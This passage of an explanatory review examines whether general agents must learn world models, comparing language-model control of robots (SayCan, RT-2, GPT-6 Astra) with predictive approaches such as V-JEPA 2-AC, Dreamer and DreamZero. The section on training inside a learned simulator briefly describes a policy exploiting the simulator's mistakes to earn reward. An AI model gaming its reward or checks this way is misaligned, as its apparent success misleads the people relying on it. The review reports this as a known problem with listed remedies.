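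This partly reconciles the theorem with Brooks, who held that robots can do without a complete internal model. Allen's lowest layer, which moved the robot away from whatever was near, is close to an agent with only immediate goals. Herbert's task had many steps, from finding a can to carrying it away, but the theorem still doesn't apply because Herbert had only one goal.

An observer can learn very little about the world from a policy for a single goal. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign one action to each state, so learning which is best gives the observer at most log₂(5²⁰), or about 46 bits of information. It gives exactly this amount if every possible environment is equally likely and the agent's reward depends only on which states it visits and isn't the same everywhere, because each policy is then equally likely to be the best. The environment has 1,900 independent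 transition probabilities, and determining them all takes policies for a wide range of goals.

The theorem is also compatible with more of Brooks's view than it first appears. The best policy for the bets about the door needs almost no memory, because it only has to know whether it has pressed a button yet, and after that it can react to the current state alone. So an agent could be nearly reactive for each goal it receives, and the observer would still recover a model by comparing its reactions to different goals. The theorem implies that a general agent must learn how its world works, but the agent could still act by direct reactions once it has learned.

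### Containing a model and using one

The 2025 conference version of the paper was called *General agents need world models*, and Richens and colleagues concluded on its poster that there is no "model-free path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. The latest version is called *General agents contain world models*, though it still argues that learning a model is unavoidable. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

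"Contain" is the better word because, in principle, an agent could pass the whole test with a stored table of answers. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the number of test goals as roughly n|A||S|², where n is the number of tries, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 100 tries in the 20-state environment, that is 200,000 goals. A table listing the right first move for each goal, plus a small table of routes between states, would let an observer recover every probability, even though the agent would only be looking up moves, like the tic-tac-toe program.

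There are two good replies to this. The first is that the model is in the agent, whereas the governor's model is arguably just an observer's interpretation. The extraction procedure is the same for every environment and starts with no information about any of them, so the probabilities it recovers must come from the agent.

The other reply is that the table is wasteful. For each transition, the 100 answers are a run of "more than k" followed by a run of "at most k", so the shortest way to store them is to record where the switch happens, which is the estimate of the probability. The table's 200,000 answers can then be replaced by 2,000 numbers, which together are the world model. An agent with limited storage would have a strong reason to keep these probabilities and work out its bets from them.

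This makes it likely that a compact network with many goals would use something like a model. But the theorem can't establish that, because it puts no limit on the agent's storage. To find out whether a network uses a model, researchers have to examine its internals.

### What the theorem assumes about robots

The theorem applies only if the agent observes the full state, but a robot in a kitchen can't see behind a closed door. It also requires that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible events such as a cup breaking. This restriction is awkward because such events are one of the main reasons to predict before acting. In the theorem, the agent also has unlimited time and the probabilities never change, whereas in a kitchen, oiling a stiff door changes how likely it is to open.

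The goals have to be long and varied. A robot competent only at goals with up to five sub-goals can fit in just two pulls of the door. If p is 0.5, the error bound is about 0.35 even for a robot that always performs as well as the best policy, which makes the estimate nearly useless. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that better-chosen bets reveal more. The observer asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, because 0.7³ is 0.343, but it prefers one success to four failures in a row, because 0.7⁴ is 0.240. Those two choices place p between about 0.28 and 0.32, with at most four pulls.

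The variety of goals is harder to reduce. The observer needs bets about every transition, and the robot has to do reasonably well at all of them. Robots that follow instructions usually get tasks like those in their training. They may fail completely at strange requests about buttons and door counts, and a failure rate of 100% makes the bound infinite.

Nayebi weakens this requirement by limiting only the agent's average failure over the test goals. His argument also covers agents that choose at random. Suppose one bet wins 70% of the time and the other 30%. An agent that chooses the worse bet with probability w falls short of the best policy by a fraction 0.4w/0.7, or about 0.57w. If it falls short by 5% on average over bets like this, it chooses wrongly less than 9% of the time, and an observer can still roughly estimate the probabilities from its choices. But the guarantee is much looser.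 With 100 tries and an average failure of 5%, it only limits the average error to about 0.24 plus a small term.

The theorem implies that an agent that can't learn how its surroundings behave can't be reliably competent at a wide range of long goals there. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. This is a reason to doubt claims of general competence in robots that have had little chance to learn about contact and weight, but it has little bearing on a robot that only loads one kind of dishwasher.

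### When the surroundings change

An earlier theorem covers changes in the environment, such as the oiled door. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent that continues to do well under a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model records which things influence which, so it can be used to predict what will happen if someone interferes with one of them.

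Adapting to changes in an environment takes more knowledge than reaching many goals in a fixed one. Suppose a door's handle and latch always move together within a single time step. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the handle moves the latch or the latch moves the handle. A robot that only has to open and close this door can plan well without knowing which part moves the other, but it needs that knowledge if someone disconnects the latch from the handle.

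The 2025 theorem and Nayebi's extension also don't require an agent to have causal knowledge of what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent may know exactly how often a gentle pull and a hard pull open the door without knowing whether a hard pull would have worked on an occasion when a gentle one failed. Nayebi proves that the transition probabilities don't determine the answers to such questions in general.

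### When the agent can't see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it can't observe the full state. Several 2026 papers address this, and their answers differ because they define the goals differently.

Cifuentes still defines goals by the true state of the world, even if the agent can't observe it. His version of the theorem holds as long as the failure rate is below one half, but he calls the result somewhat counterintuitive. If the robot's cameras are off, it can press a button, then move at random until it has happened to pull the handle 100 times. This is as good as any other policy because there is no deadline. The robot could succeed without finding out that it had, and its choice of button would contain all its knowledge of the door. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if time mattered. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes,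 because an agent that always observes the same thing doesn't need to know anything about the world behind its observations.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume instead that the environment can be reset, so that an observer can recreate the same history and test the agent again. They show that an agent optimal at a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. The resets need not be exact. Assuming resets is more realistic for a simulator, or a laboratory where somebody puts the cup back after each trial, than for a home.

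Nayebi's result is the most relevant to the closed cupboard. He accepts that the true transition probabilities can't be recovered in general, since different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, but he proves that memory is necessary. Suppose a robot saw a shelf before the cupboard door closed, and the shelf was equally likely to be empty or full. The robot now has to bet on whether a cup will fit, which it does 90% of the time if the shelf was empty and 10% if it was full. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, and it wins half the time however it bets. A robot that remembers the shelf can win 90% of the time. Any robot that wins more than half the time must therefore have a memory that differs between the two cases.

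*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also studies memory, but for an agent that isn't told which task or environment it faces. Such an agent can learn about its situation only from its own history, so whatever it knows about it has to be in its memory.

These arguments apply to any form of memory, whether it is a written note or a state inside a neural network. They apply only to differences that the tasks test. If a robot's tasks never depend on what is behind the door, it can forget the shelf there and still get a perfect score.

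## The view that general-purpose language models already represent enough of the world

A general agent has to learn how its surroundings behave, but the theorems don't establish what kinds of data it can learn this from. Some researchers think that text, images and code are enough. In their view, a large language model already has most of the knowledge a robot needs before anyone connects the two.

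### The argument from pretraining

Pretraining is the stage in which a network learns to predict the next piece of its data. Suppose a character in a story tilts a tray with a full glass on it. To predict the next sentence well, the network has to account for the glass sliding. Over millions of different stories, it will do this more reliably if it has learned something about slopes and friction than if it has memorized phrases. Images add information about shape and depth, and code adds exact geometry, because a program that draws a gearbox is correct only if the gears' teeth mesh.

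On this view, a language model can also control a robot without anyone training a robot policy. A hand position is three numbers, so a network that can write coordinates for a gear in a design program can also write them for a gripper. GPT-6 Astra's history fits this account. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the model's work on a circuit board and a car transmission. Williams (2026) says in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that this jump in spatial reasoning made people wonder whether Astra could control robots.

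Both steps are open to doubt. Training a model to predict text rewards only knowledge that improves its predictions, and people rarely write down how hard they squeeze an egg. Knowledge detailed enough to describe a scene may also be too coarse for acting in it. "The cup is left of the plate" is true whether the gap is 5 cm or 15 cm, but a robot needs a more precise position to grip the cup.

### SayCan: the language model chooses a skill

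The first systems to use this knowledge relied on it for much less. SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, had a fixed list of skills such as "pick up the sponge", each with its own trained controller. The language model only helped choose among these skills.

SayCan scored each skill by multiplying two probabilities, then ran the skill with the highest score. The first was the probability the language model assigned to the skill's description as the next step of the instruction. The second was the chance that the skill would succeed, which a separate network trained on robot experience estimated from the current camera image.

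For example, a robot might be told to clean up a spill while the sponge is on a counter across the room:

| Skill | Language model's score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the counter | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The robot goes to the counter, although the language model alone would have chosen to pick up the sponge. SayCan then scores the skills again. From the counter, picking up the sponge might have a language score of 0.7 and a chance of success of 0.8, so the product of the two rises to 0.56 and the robot picks it up.

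The language model in SayCan never received an image. It supplied general knowledge, such as that a placemat makes a poor rag (Williams's example), while the system's other network supplied information about the room. SayCan is therefore good evidence that language models can identify which household steps make sense, but no evidence that they can represent a particular scene well enough to move in it.

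### RT-2: movements as tokens

RT-2, which Google released in 2023, had the language model choose the robot's movements as well. A language model outputs a series of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of words and word fragments. Google's researchers divided the range of each movement quantity into 256 equal bins and assigned a token to each bin. If the hand could shift by up to 10 cm either way along an axis, each bin would be about 0.8 mm wide, and bin 192 would mean a shift of about 5 cm in the positive direction.

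Researchers took a model that already handled images and text and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model had to predict an action as eight tokens, just as it would predict the words of an answer. Three tokens gave the shift of the robot's hand, three gave its rotation, one set the gripper, and one indicated whether to stop. Ordinary software then turned the tokens back into numbers.

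The researchers kept web images and text in the training data, and knowledge from the web carried over to the robot. RT-2 could put an object on a particular number or icon, for instance, although the robot demonstrations included no such commands. But the researchers also reported that web data had not given the robot any new motions. The result provides only half of what the argument from pretraining needs, because RT-2 learned what a "3" looks like from the web but learned how to carry a banana to it from robot data.

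### GPT-6 Astra: the model writes the hand's movement

In the Astra experiments, the model gets no robot training. Instead, the harness supplies a written explanation of what the numbers mean, and the model writes the numbers. Zhou and colleagues' version shows what happens in one decision cycle.

Astra receives the latest camera images, the measured position of the hand and the history of the session. Suppose the hand is at (0.40, 0.10, 0.30), in metres, and Astra estimates from the images that the cup is ahead of the hand, slightly to one side and lower. Astra outputs a shift, such as (0.06, −0.02, −0.10), then four numbers for a rotation, a gripper value between 0 and 1, and a limit on how many small steps the arm may take. The software adds the shift to the measured position, which gives a target of (0.46, 0.08, 0.20), and moves the arm towards it in those steps. It rejects any step that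 the joints can't make, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid the table or that the grasp will hold.

If the hand then stops 1.5 cm too high and the next images show a finger resting on the cup's rim, Astra might raise the hand by 3 cm, shift it sideways and try again.

The hard part is converting positions in a flat image into metres along the robot's own axes. RT-2 learned this conversion from robot demonstrations. Astra has to work it out from what else it learned in training, unless that training included similar demonstrations.

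Xu Huazhe, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University who also founded a robotics company, thinks that Astra understands three-dimensional space. In *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), a survey of the Chinese robotics industry's reaction to Astra, he describes asking it to put a flower in a vase after his team had split the lower end of the stem. The fork was too wide for the neck of the vase, so Astra first pinched it together. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and it controlled an arm to do the same on the first try. It is easy to show only the successful demonstrations, but they are hard to explain if the model only associates words with words.

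### Who expects general models to take over

Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movements well. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, goes further and predicts that GPT-7 might solve the whole problem of robot intelligence in 2027. He was impressed that Astra, with no extra training, could control a Unitree robot as it recognized the paints on a palette, changed colours and washed the brushes. The pace of improvement also supports their view, since 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate on 16 real two-armed tasks within two months.

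OpenAI has reorganized its robotics work around the same idea. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the company moved its robotics researchers into its main research group. A spokesperson said OpenAI's researchers had expected at the start of the year to make progress on robotics by building on video generators such as Sora, but then found that general-purpose models worked directly. Guanya Shi, who teaches robotics at Carnegie Mellon, takes the move as a sign that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem". The move is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI is also under pressure to cut costs and has dropped Sora.

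Many doubts are about getting the model to work on a robot. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. Chen Boyuan, who founded a robotics start-up, used GPT-6 to control a gripper and found that picking up a cup could take 40 minutes to an hour. Chen concludes that physical AI needs its own base model. Jia Peng, co-founder of another start-up, grants that Astra has a general understanding of spaces and surroundings, but expects something productive to take three to five years.

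These are good reasons not to put Astra in a kitchen today, but a slow model could still represent a kitchen very well. Wang Qian, the chief executive of X Square Robot, also disputes the central claim. In 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026), Wang says that intelligence learned in other fields is unlikely to carry over to robots, and that general models can't run on robots at a reasonable speed.

Several of these people have money at stake. Unitree sells robot bodies, which become more valuable if anyone can rent a model to control them, whereas X Square Robot develops the specialized models that Astra might replace. An informal poll may be a better guide to opinion. It covered more than 100 researchers at IROS, a robotics conference held in Pittsburgh around the start of October. According to an investor whom 徐 quotes, about a third thought robotics research was over, while the largest group saw large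 models as a tool.

### Did Astra learn from robot data?

The main objection to the argument from pretraining is that Astra's skill may come from robot data. OpenAI had reasons to include some. It wound down its first robotics team in 2020, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited a shortage of robot data as a cause. When it returned to robotics, it began by collecting data. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reported in January that about 100 data collectors were training a robot arm to do household tasks at a laboratory opened in February 2025.

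OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, is the company's most direct statement about the training data, and it neither mentions robot data nor rules it out. It lists text, images, audio and more than a million hours of video, some of it collected as late as August 2026. OpenAI left the box for other kinds of data empty, but it could have counted recordings of robot movements as text, since they are lists of numbers. The summary also mentions private third-party datasets covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts", and data that OpenAI and its vendors made for "a wide variety of tasks". Either could include robot data. But the summary says the audiovisual material was used through captions, transcripts and similar text, and a caption loses most of what a video shows about how a hand moves.

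In November, 定焦One reported that OpenAI had bought about 10 million hours of embodied data, meaning records of physical work by robots or people, between September 2025 and August or September 2026. This was supposedly about 70% of the American supply. 定焦One attributed Astra's ability with robots to this data, and cited a recent report by the bank Nomura for the purchase figure.

A Nomura report of 5 July 2026 does contain the figure of 10 million hours. According to 赵's summary in *野村谈人形机器人*, the figure is the amount of data the whole industry would need each year if it shipped about 100,000 humanoid robots annually. A July report could not have counted purchases made in August. Either Nomura published a later estimate that happens to use the same number, or someone reported a forecast of the industry's demand as a purchase by OpenAI.

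The claim also seems inconsistent with the same article's estimate that the industry has only millions of hours of cleaned, usable data, though they could both be true if much of what OpenAI bought was unusable. The price doesn't rule out the claim either. Nomura gives a price of 100 to 300 yuan per hour for the cheapest recordings of people at work, so 10 million hours would cost 1 to 3 billion yuan (very roughly $140 million to $430 million), which OpenAI could afford. Still, the 10-million-hour figure is too poorly supported to rely on.

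There is better reason to think that OpenAI buys some embodied data. 投中网's *谁在给OpenAI供应具身数据？* ("Who is supplying OpenAI with embodied data?", 2026) describes a young Silicon Valley company that sells records of hands-on work by thousands of people. OpenAI's job advertisements also support this. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) reports 27 robotics openings on 19 September, up from 11 in May, including jobs running large, continuously operating sites with real robots. However, people hired after Astra's release could not have collected data for it.

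Other explanations of Astra's spatial skill don't involve robots. Some people in the industry suspect that OpenAI hired many workers to build 3D models and label paths through space. Li Tianyu, of the start-up Yuance Weilai, thinks instead that Astra learned about three-dimensional space through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, while writing programs in virtual environments. The gearboxes and circuit boards fit both guesses, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows which is correct.

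### What depends on the answer

If OpenAI did train Astra on robot data, the demonstrations don't show that language and ordinary images are enough. Astra would then be closer to RT-2, with a far larger model and perhaps far more varied data. The demonstrations would still show that a single general network can choose movements without a separate robot policy, which is all that Wang Xingxing's prediction requires. Some people who expect general models to win think Astra's weaknesses will shrink once it has enough data about physical contact, which suggests that they don't expect text and images alone to be enough.

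The type of data would matter as well. When a person steers a robot by remote control, the recording pairs each image with the command that followed, which is the connection Astra needs between images and distances in metres. Video from a camera on a worker's head contains no robot commands. It could teach a model how a drawer responds to a pull, but the model would have to learn to produce coordinates by other means. Nomura attributes 40–50% of the hours of humanoid training data to first-person video and similar recordings made without a robot, and about 30% to remote control. Even a confirmed purchase of 10 million hours would therefore leave much of the question open.

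If OpenAI used no such data, Astra's successes are strong evidence that a model can learn enough about space from text, images and code to do simple manipulation. That evidence does not extend to tasks at which Astra usually fails. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two. A lack of knowledge about contact and force would explain the gap, but so would small errors in judging distance.

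OpenAI could settle the matter by training a similar model without robot data. Outsiders can only test Astra on robots that are unlikely to resemble any in its training, for example by giving it an oddly proportioned arm or swapping the controller's axes. Xu Huazhe has noticed that Astra soon adjusts to an unfamiliar robot's speed and reach, and that it raises the robot's hand after hitting a table. This counts a little against the idea that Astra is repeating memorized movements, but a model trained on many different robots might have learned to adjust in the same way.

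## The view that robots need a model trained to predict physical change

Some researchers doubt that text and still images can teach a robot how things move when pushed. They want robots to have a model trained mainly to predict physical change. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In 2025 he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which develops such models.

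### LeCun's argument

LeCun repeated his case in Seoul on 12 October 2026, after Astra's release. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him as saying that a system acting in the world must be able to "predict the consequences of its own actions". He asked how anyone could otherwise make sure that it would act safely or accomplish its task. A system with this ability could also plan a sequence of actions towards a goal instead of imitating patterns in human data.

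He also holds that language models don't acquire this ability. Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* that he grants they capture the knowledge in text, images and video, but thinks they lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. In his view, predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, but most real-world information is much less predictable. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, draws a similar contrast. In an essay quoted in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), she writes that language models learn the structure of text, while world models learn things such as "how objects respond to force".

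LeCun's first claim fits the theorem that a general agent must learn how its surroundings behave. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to predict anything when it acts, or to learn from a separate predictive model. His second claim is empirical. He has a company to promote, and the evidence he gave in Seoul is weak. He pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. Robots with predictive models can't do these things either, so the examples show that something is missing but not what it is.

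People who build predictive robot models make a more specific argument about vision-language-action models (VLAs). In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe that a VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift but fails to untie a shoelace if the robot data didn't include that skill. Captioned photographs can show a tied lace and a loose one, but not the pull that loosens it, which a video would show.

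### Planning in a learned feature space

LeCun prefers a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He and his colleagues at Meta applied it to robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025).

They first trained an encoder, a network that turns each patch of a video into a list of numbers called features. They hid some of the patches, and a second network had to predict their features from the visible ones. The encoder could have made this trivial by giving every patch the same features. To prevent that, the researchers computed the target features with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training couldn't directly adjust. The training data included more than a million hours of internet video and no robot commands.

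The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm. The predictor was trained to predict the features of the image a quarter of a second later from the features of the current image and the movement of the robot's hand. The recordings didn't need labels for the task or whether it succeeded, because even a failed grasp shows what a movement does. The complete system is called V-JEPA 2-AC, with "AC" short for "action-conditioned".

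To choose a movement, the system searches over predicted futures:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into features z, and a picture of the goal into features z_g.
2. The planner draws random candidate sequences of actions.
3. For each candidate â, the predictor P estimates the features that would result, given the hand's current state s. The candidate's score is the distance from the goal, E(â) = ‖P(â; s, z) − z_g‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of features.
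4. The planner shifts its random draws towards the candidates with the lowest scores and draws again, for several rounds.
5. The robot executes only the first action of the final sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a VLA they had trained further on recordings from the same robot dataset. Each figure below is an average over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

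| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup to a position | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box to a position | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The system succeeded more often at pick-and-place than at grasping, even though placing a cup requires grasping it first. The researchers gave it more help with pick-and-place. They supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the finished task, and the system worked toward each one in turn for a fixed number of steps. Brooks's complaint that researchers did the hard part themselves applies here too, because the researchers had already decided that the robot should grasp the cup before moving it.

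In the timed tests, the planner also looked only one action ahead. It compared 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on one graphics processor, so a pick-and-place attempt of 18 steps needed nearly five minutes of computing. A planner that looks only one step ahead would reject putting the cup down to free the gripper, because that step makes the scene look less like the goal.

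Researchers have since tried to make the system find its own intermediate goals. In October, Quentin Garrido, one of the main contributors to V-JEPA 2 and now at AMI Labs, described a version with two world models. The upper model chooses intermediate goals, such as approaching the object, and the lower one works out the movements. 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that this raised an arm's success rate at pick-and-place from 0% to 70%.

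*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tests a related method, RS-JEPA, on six harder tasks. In one of them, a cup blocks a drawer that the robot has to open. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, while RS-JEPA moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12. Over all six tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 24 of 120 trials and RS-JEPA in 64. Both planners started from the same world model and had 360 practice episodes on the robot, but RS-JEPA used its practice to learn which intermediate goals it could reach. Without that practice, it succeeded 26 times. This supports Garrido's view that finding ways to use a model's predictions now matters more than making the predictions slightly better.

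### Practising inside a learned simulator

A robot can also make its predictions in advance. The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began developing in 2019, train a policy inside a learned world model, so the policy doesn't need to search through possible actions when it acts.

The robot first collects some real experience. From this, the system trains a world model that compresses each observation into a compact state z, and predicts the next state and the reward, a number that measures success at the task. The policy then starts from a remembered situation and chooses actions, while the model predicts what would follow. After 15 or so imagined steps, the system adds up the predicted rewards. In a simplified form, the total is

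R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₅ + γ¹⁵V(z₁₅)

where r is the predicted reward at each step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and V is another network's estimate of all the reward still to come. The system adjusts the policy to increase R, and the robot goes back to the real world to collect more experience.

V makes these short imagined runs useful. If putting a cup on a shelf takes 100 steps, a run of 15 steps may never reach the reward. But V(z₁₅) should be higher if the cup ends up closer to the shelf, so the policy can still learn from the run.

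Wang and colleagues trace this line of work from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* to DayDreamer, which applied the approach to physical robots in 2022. In DayDreamer, a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a hand-built simulator. The trained policy chooses each action without comparing alternatives, much like Kirsh's creature that is "pre-tuned to the future". But it acts on a state that carries information from earlier observations, so it isn't strictly reactive.

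A policy that practises in a learned simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay in a half-closed gripper, the policy may learn to half-close the gripper because that is quicker. Wang and colleagues list several remedies, including keeping imagined runs short and making the policy more conservative. The robot's real experience also corrects the model, but the robot may have to fail a few times to get that experience. Someone also has to define a reward for each task, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needs only a picture of the goal.

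### World action models

A world action model (WAM) reverses the order of prediction. V-JEPA 2-AC starts with a possible action and predicts its result. A WAM starts with the instruction, predicts what the cameras would record as the robot carries it out, and infers the movements that would produce that video. Ye and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities:

p(v, a | h, c, q) = p(v | h, c, q) × p(a | h, v, q)

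Here v is the future video, a the sequence of actions, h the images so far, c the instruction and q the robot's joint readings. The first factor is a video prediction. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the movements that lead from one image to the next. It leaves out the instruction, on the assumption that the video already contains everything the instruction implies about the movements. If the predicted video shows the gripper pulling a cupboard door open, the robot doesn't need the words "open the cupboard" to determine how to move its arm.

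This split is appealing because only the second factor needs recordings of robot commands. Video from any source, such as someone's video of a cupboard, can help with the first.

DreamZero, which Ye and colleagues built at Nvidia, trains one network to predict both the future video and the robot's actions. The network has 14 billion parameters and started as a video generator trained on web video. It begins with random noise in place of the video and the actions, then removes the noise in steps until it has a 1.6-second chunk of both. The robot executes the actions while the network computes the next chunk. The system then replaces the predicted images with the real ones in its memory, which covers about six seconds. The first version took 5.7 seconds to compute a chunk. Better hardware and software cut this to 0.15 seconds.

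The researchers trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of people steering a two-armed robot through homes, shops and offices, then tested it in new places with new objects. They scored each trial by the share of the task completed. On kinds of task in the training data, DreamZero averaged 62.2%, against 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model (VLA). On ten new tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the scores were 39.5% and 16.3%. The VLAs were trained on the same 500 hours, after earlier training on thousands of hours of other robot data. They often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earned them partial credit.

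Partial credit makes DreamZero look more capable than it is. On a different, single-armed robot, it completed 9 of its 40 trials of new tasks, while the two VLAs completed 5 and 3. It is also weak at tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

The researchers also tested whether a robot can learn from video without robot commands. They added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, and DreamZero's average score on them rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are about 8 and 10 percentage points, so chance could explain some of the gain. But 20 minutes of video of another robot gave a similar improvement.

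These results are good evidence that pretraining on video prepares a network for new movements better than pretraining on captioned images does. They don't show that DreamZero has to predict video while it acts. Researchers can test that only by removing the prediction.

DreamZero also lacks the ability LeCun asks for, because it can't directly predict the result of a candidate action. Its video prediction depends on the instruction instead, so it forecasts how the task might go well, not what would happen if the robot let go of the cup now.

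### When the predictions are wrong

A generated video can look realistic and still be physically wrong. A cup might slide through a cupboard door, or a drawer might open before the gripper touches it. Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video, and the robot carried out whatever the video showed.

Ye and colleagues find this encouraging, because better video generators should then produce better robots. In their tests on easy pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 50% and a 5-billion-parameter version scored 21%, partly because the smaller one more often generated things that weren't there. Their hope is reasonable for mistakes that are visible in a video, but less convincing for grip force, which a camera barely registers. Brooks's objection about touch applies to these models too, although Ye and colleagues suggest that future WAMs could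 predict touch and force as well as images.

Inaccurate predictions can still be useful. When Assran and colleagues plotted the scores of different movements in one reaching task, V-JEPA 2-AC rated a shift of about 5 cm as best, although the correct shift was 10 cm. The arm still came within 4 cm of its target in all three reaching tests they plotted, because the system moved it in the right direction and then observed the scene again. Part of the system's success therefore depends on continuing to sense the world, as Brooks advised.

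Looking again is also the main answer to the objection that errors compound. When a model predicts several steps, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so small errors grow. Longer plans are also harder to search. With ten possible movements at each step, there are ten one-step plans but ten billion ten-step plans. V-JEPA 2-AC responds by replanning after every action, and DreamZero by replacing its predicted images with real ones. Ye and colleagues say that this replacement eliminates the compounding of errors, but the new images can't correct an error within the chunk that the robot is already executing, which lasts 1.6 seconds, more than long enough to drop a cup.

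Replanning therefore works well for mistakes the robot can undo, but to avoid irreversible ones, the robot needs a correct prediction before it moves. Planning with intermediate goals helps because the upper model needs only a few long steps instead of the many short ones a single model would need, but the upper model's predictions can still be wrong.

### Features or pixels

LeCun and the builders of video models agree that robots should learn physical change mainly from video, but they disagree about how much of the future a model should predict. Assran and colleagues argue that a model trained to generate images has to account for every blade of grass in a field, although nobody can predict where each blade will be. A JEPA can leave such details out of its features and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. *From World Models to World Action Models* adds lighting,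 texture and sensor noise to the details that a model may predict needlessly.

DreamZero's generator and a JEPA both work with compressed features, so the dispute isn't literally about pixels. Of the two, only DreamZero's generator needs features that contain enough information to redraw the picture.

This means a JEPA needs less computation, but it might leave out something that matters, because its training favours what is predictable, which isn't always what a task requires. For example, a person's next step is hard to predict, but a robot carrying hot tea has to allow for it. Models that predict video can also build on very large existing video generators, and people can watch a predicted video to find out what went wrong.

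Assran and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, in the same planner as V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos needed four minutes per action even though it evaluated only a tenth as many candidates, so each candidate took about 150 times as long. In the laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos never succeeded at pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. But V-JEPA 2-AC's own developers ran the test, and they had to adapt Cosmos to the robot themselves. The speed gap also matters less for DreamZero, which generates one future per decision instead of hundreds.

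There is a separate disagreement about how to get from a prediction to an action. LeCun wants the robot to compare the results of different actions, while WAMs generate the actions directly. Researchers have tried all four combinations:

| | Search over actions | Generate actions directly |
|---|---|---|
| Predict features | V-JEPA 2-AC | JEPA-WAM |
| Predict video | Cosmos in the planner | DreamZero |

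In *JEPA-WAM*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) train a policy to predict V-JEPA features as well as actions, then remove the feature prediction when the robot is running. When they added this training task to the VLA π0.5, its success rate on a simulated benchmark with altered scenes rose from 84.5% to 86.3%. The gain is small, but the method does not require generating video.

JEPA-WAM keeps LeCun's features but does not compare the consequences of actions. LeCun thought a robot could act safely because it would make that comparison. Garrido has proposed making it with less computation by having a VLA suggest a few actions and a world model check the likely result of each. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to check 8,000 candidates, or about 2 milliseconds each. At that rate, checking ten suggestions one step ahead would take about 0.02 seconds.

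## Whether trained networks hold states that track the physical scene

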